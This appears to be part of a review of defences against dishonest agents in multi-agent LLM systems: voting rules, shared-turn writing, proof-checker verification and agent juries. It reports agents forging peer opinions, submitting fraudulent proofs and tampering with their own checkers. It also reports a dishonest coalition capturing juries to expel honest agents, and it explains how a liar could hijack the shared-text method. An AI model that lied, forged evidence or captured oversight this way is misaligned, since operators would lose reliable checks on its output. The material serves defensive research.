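A group can also vote first and discuss only if the vote is close. In the example with seven agents and two liars, suppose an answer needs five of the first votes. The group then accepts the right answer 33% of the time and a wrong one 6% of the time, whereas under a simple majority it accepts a wrong one 26% of the time. In the remaining 61% of cases, it reaches no decision and can start a discussion or ask a human. *LLMs as a Jury* recommends using split votes as a signal to abstain or spend more computation, but warns that models that share a misconception may be unanimous and wrong.

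*SkillSieve* (2026) applies this idea to detecting malicious code in add-on packages for AI agents. Three models from different developers inspect a package separately, and a unanimous verdict is final. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. Two votes out of three are then enough to call the package malicious, but a package with only two votes for "safe" goes to a human.

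The rule makes it harder for a liar to cause the more serious mistake, which is approving a malicious package. If one of the three models is a liar, it has to convince both of the others during the discussion to get a malicious package approved, but only one of them to block a harmless package.

A different compromise is to let agents read others' opinions but keep their first answers as a fallback. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that models acting as judges readily accepted invented opinions attributed to other judges. Its remedy compares each quoted opinion with the majority of the other judges' independent votes. If the two conflict, the software discards the quoted opinion and keeps the judge's original verdict. This blocks forged opinions that contradict the majority, but it also discards an honest judge's correct opinion when most of the panel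 is wrong.

### One answer written in turns

Plain voting can't reliably choose the right answer when a majority of agents are dishonest, even if one of the outvoted agents has noticed a decisive objection. Jiayuan Liu, Shiyi Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Consensus Trap* that this holds for any rule that uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. With five agents, a rule that withstands two corrupted agents must usually choose the answer with three votes over the answer with two. When three agents are corrupted, the split is the same but the wrong answer has three votes, so the rule usually chooses it. This result is closely related to He and Yu's proof that counting votes cannot establish truth.

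To avoid this problem, the researchers let agents influence the reasoning before there is an answer to vote on. Five agents take turns writing one shared solution. Each writes at most 100 tokens, or a few sentences, and the next agent continues from there. If the text is about to recommend a hotel with too few rooms for the travellers, an honest agent can point this out on its turn, and every agent after it reads the objection. The group writes five such texts and takes a majority vote on their conclusions.

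In the experiments, some agents had a private note in their prompt, such as a statement that the user was confident that a particular wrong answer was correct. With Llama 3.3 70B on algebra problems, the results were:

| Agents with the misleading note, out of five | Plain vote | Vote on five shared texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 82% |
| 2 | 78% | 79% |
| 3 | 11% | 69% |
| 4 | 4% | 47% |

Across five models and six sets of problems, the shared texts beat the plain vote by 25.1 points on average when most agents had the note. When only a minority had it, the two methods were level on average, but some groups did much worse with the shared texts. With two misled agents out of five, a Qwen coding model scored 17 points lower on the algebra problems than it did with a plain vote.

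*The Consensus Trap* also tested an ordinary debate, in which agents read one another's full answers and revise their own. Debate scored 5.2 points below the plain vote when a minority had the note and 4.0 points above it when a majority did. An operator who expects most agents to be honest so has good reason to skip the debate, especially since it allowed twice as much text.

The researchers' explanation is that honest turns help more than corrupted turns hurt. Let R be the smallest expected improvement from an honest turn and D the largest expected damage from a corrupted one. The text improves on average as long as the share of corrupted agents is below

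R / (R + D).

With three corrupted agents out of five, this requires 2R > 3D. On 32 algebra problems, the researchers measured how each turn changed the odds of the right answer against the planted one. On average, an honest turn raised the logarithm of these odds by 0.352, and a corrupted turn lowered it by only 0.047. A full cycle of five turns multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Because these are averages and R and D are worst cases, the measurements support the explanation but don't establish the guarantee.

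Corrupted turns did little damage, which shows how mild the adversary was. The "corrupted" agents were ordinary models given a misleading hint, and they often accepted a correct argument once one had been made. The method works partly because corrupted agents can be persuaded too. A stronger version of the hint, which ordered agents to choose the wrong answer, gave a similar pattern, though the size of the gain varied between models.

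A deliberate liar could do much more harm. The algorithm ends a text when any agent ends it, so a liar could write a false conclusion on its first turn and end the text. In the test on 32 problems, a text took about 26 turns, so each agent had around five chances to do this. One liar among five agents could therefore decide all five texts, whereas in a plain vote it would control only one of the five answers. The researchers tested only fixed notes and problems with checkable answers, and they leave adaptive adversaries for future work.

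### Checks that don't count votes

An outside check is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer regardless of how many agents support it. It might run a program on test cases, verify a mathematical proof, or pass the answer to a verifier the operator trusts. A sound check never accepts a false answer, even if every agent endorses it.

If the check also accepts every correct answer, one correct agent is enough. In the group of seven with two liars, at least one of the five honest agents is right 99.97% of the time, while a majority of the seven is right 74% of the time. If the question is harder and each honest agent is right only 20% of the time, these figures fall to 67% and less than 1%.

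A check also makes discussion much safer if the operator saves every agent's first answer and checks it along with the final one. A liar who talks an agent out of the right answer then achieves nothing, because the abandoned answer is still checked, and agents can still correct their mistakes through discussion. This comes close to what Choi and colleagues achieved with the answer key.

Few checks are perfectly sound. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A test can also reject correct answers, as the faulty test in Vaid's programming tasks did.

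Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof. *OEIS Open* (2026) used it to judge agents' proofs of conjectures about integer sequences. The agents could have tampered with the copies of Lean on their own machines, so only the text of each proof left those machines. Separate software compiled the text with a clean copy of Lean and replayed every part of it through a fresh kernel. The operator still has to trust the kernel, the surrounding software and the isolation between machines, but an agent can't influence any of these by writing persuasively.

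The researchers then ran a second checker on all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions for 492 conjectures. It confirmed every accepted proof except those for five conjectures, whose formal statements had a defect. No proof checker can rule out such defects. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes, about its own nine machine-checked solutions to open conjectures, that Lean guarantees that the formal statement is proved, but not that it means the same as the original question. If a translator accidentally writes a theorem about "every number that is both odd and even", the theorem is trivially true because no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

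Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question, and that may again be a panel of models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has one model translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original. Six jurors, three from each of two model families, then vote on whether the translation matches the original. They also vote on whether the statement has loopholes, such as assumptions that nothing can satisfy. A statement passes only if at least two jurors from each family approve it in both votes. The jurors don't see one another's verdicts, so none can persuade the rest, and a flaw confined to one family isn't enough to pass a bad statement.

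A mechanical check can also cover part of a judgment. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, used three small models to judge whether attacks on coding agents had succeeded. A judge that reported a success had to quote evidence from the record of the agent's actions, and software rejected the verdict if none of the quoted lines appeared there. The same rule would catch a lying agent that invents a quotation in a debate, but not one that misinterprets a real quotation.

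### Who runs the check

A sound check is of little use if a dishonest party reports its results. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents from three organisations, with rules against harming one another. In one version, a dishonest central host enforced the rules. It upheld all 55 false reports, each time punishing an innocent agent from one of the two honest organisations. The other three versions had no such punishments.

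Classical fault tolerance can solve this problem. A fixed program gives the same result on every machine, and no message can persuade it to give a different one. He and Yu note that when all honest replicas can run the same test and get the same result, ordinary consensus protocols can make passing that test a condition for accepting a value. Four separately controlled machines running the same proof checker can therefore tolerate one that reports a false result. The one-third bound applies here in its original form because the voting machines are not language models.

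When no program can settle a question, operators may use a jury of agents. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study of such juries, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*. The agents, most running Gemini 4 models, worked on conjectures in Lean, much as in the earlier DeepMind simulation where false proofs spread. When the agents had no means of enforcement, 44–50% of the proofs were fraudulent. When agents could report one another and juries could impose penalties, the group retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent.

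This broke down when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the group. The coalition took over the juries of fellow agents and used them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted the coalition better.

The coalition's size strongly affects how many juries it controls. Suppose juries of seven, drawn at random from a large group, decide by majority. A coalition with a fifth of the agents has a majority on 3% of juries, one with a third has a majority on 17%, and one with half has a majority on 50%. If a coalition of 50 among 100 agents then expels ten honest ones, its share rises to 56%, and it controls about 62% of later juries. A smaller coalition could reach the same level of control if its members on a jury can persuade honest jurors before the vote.
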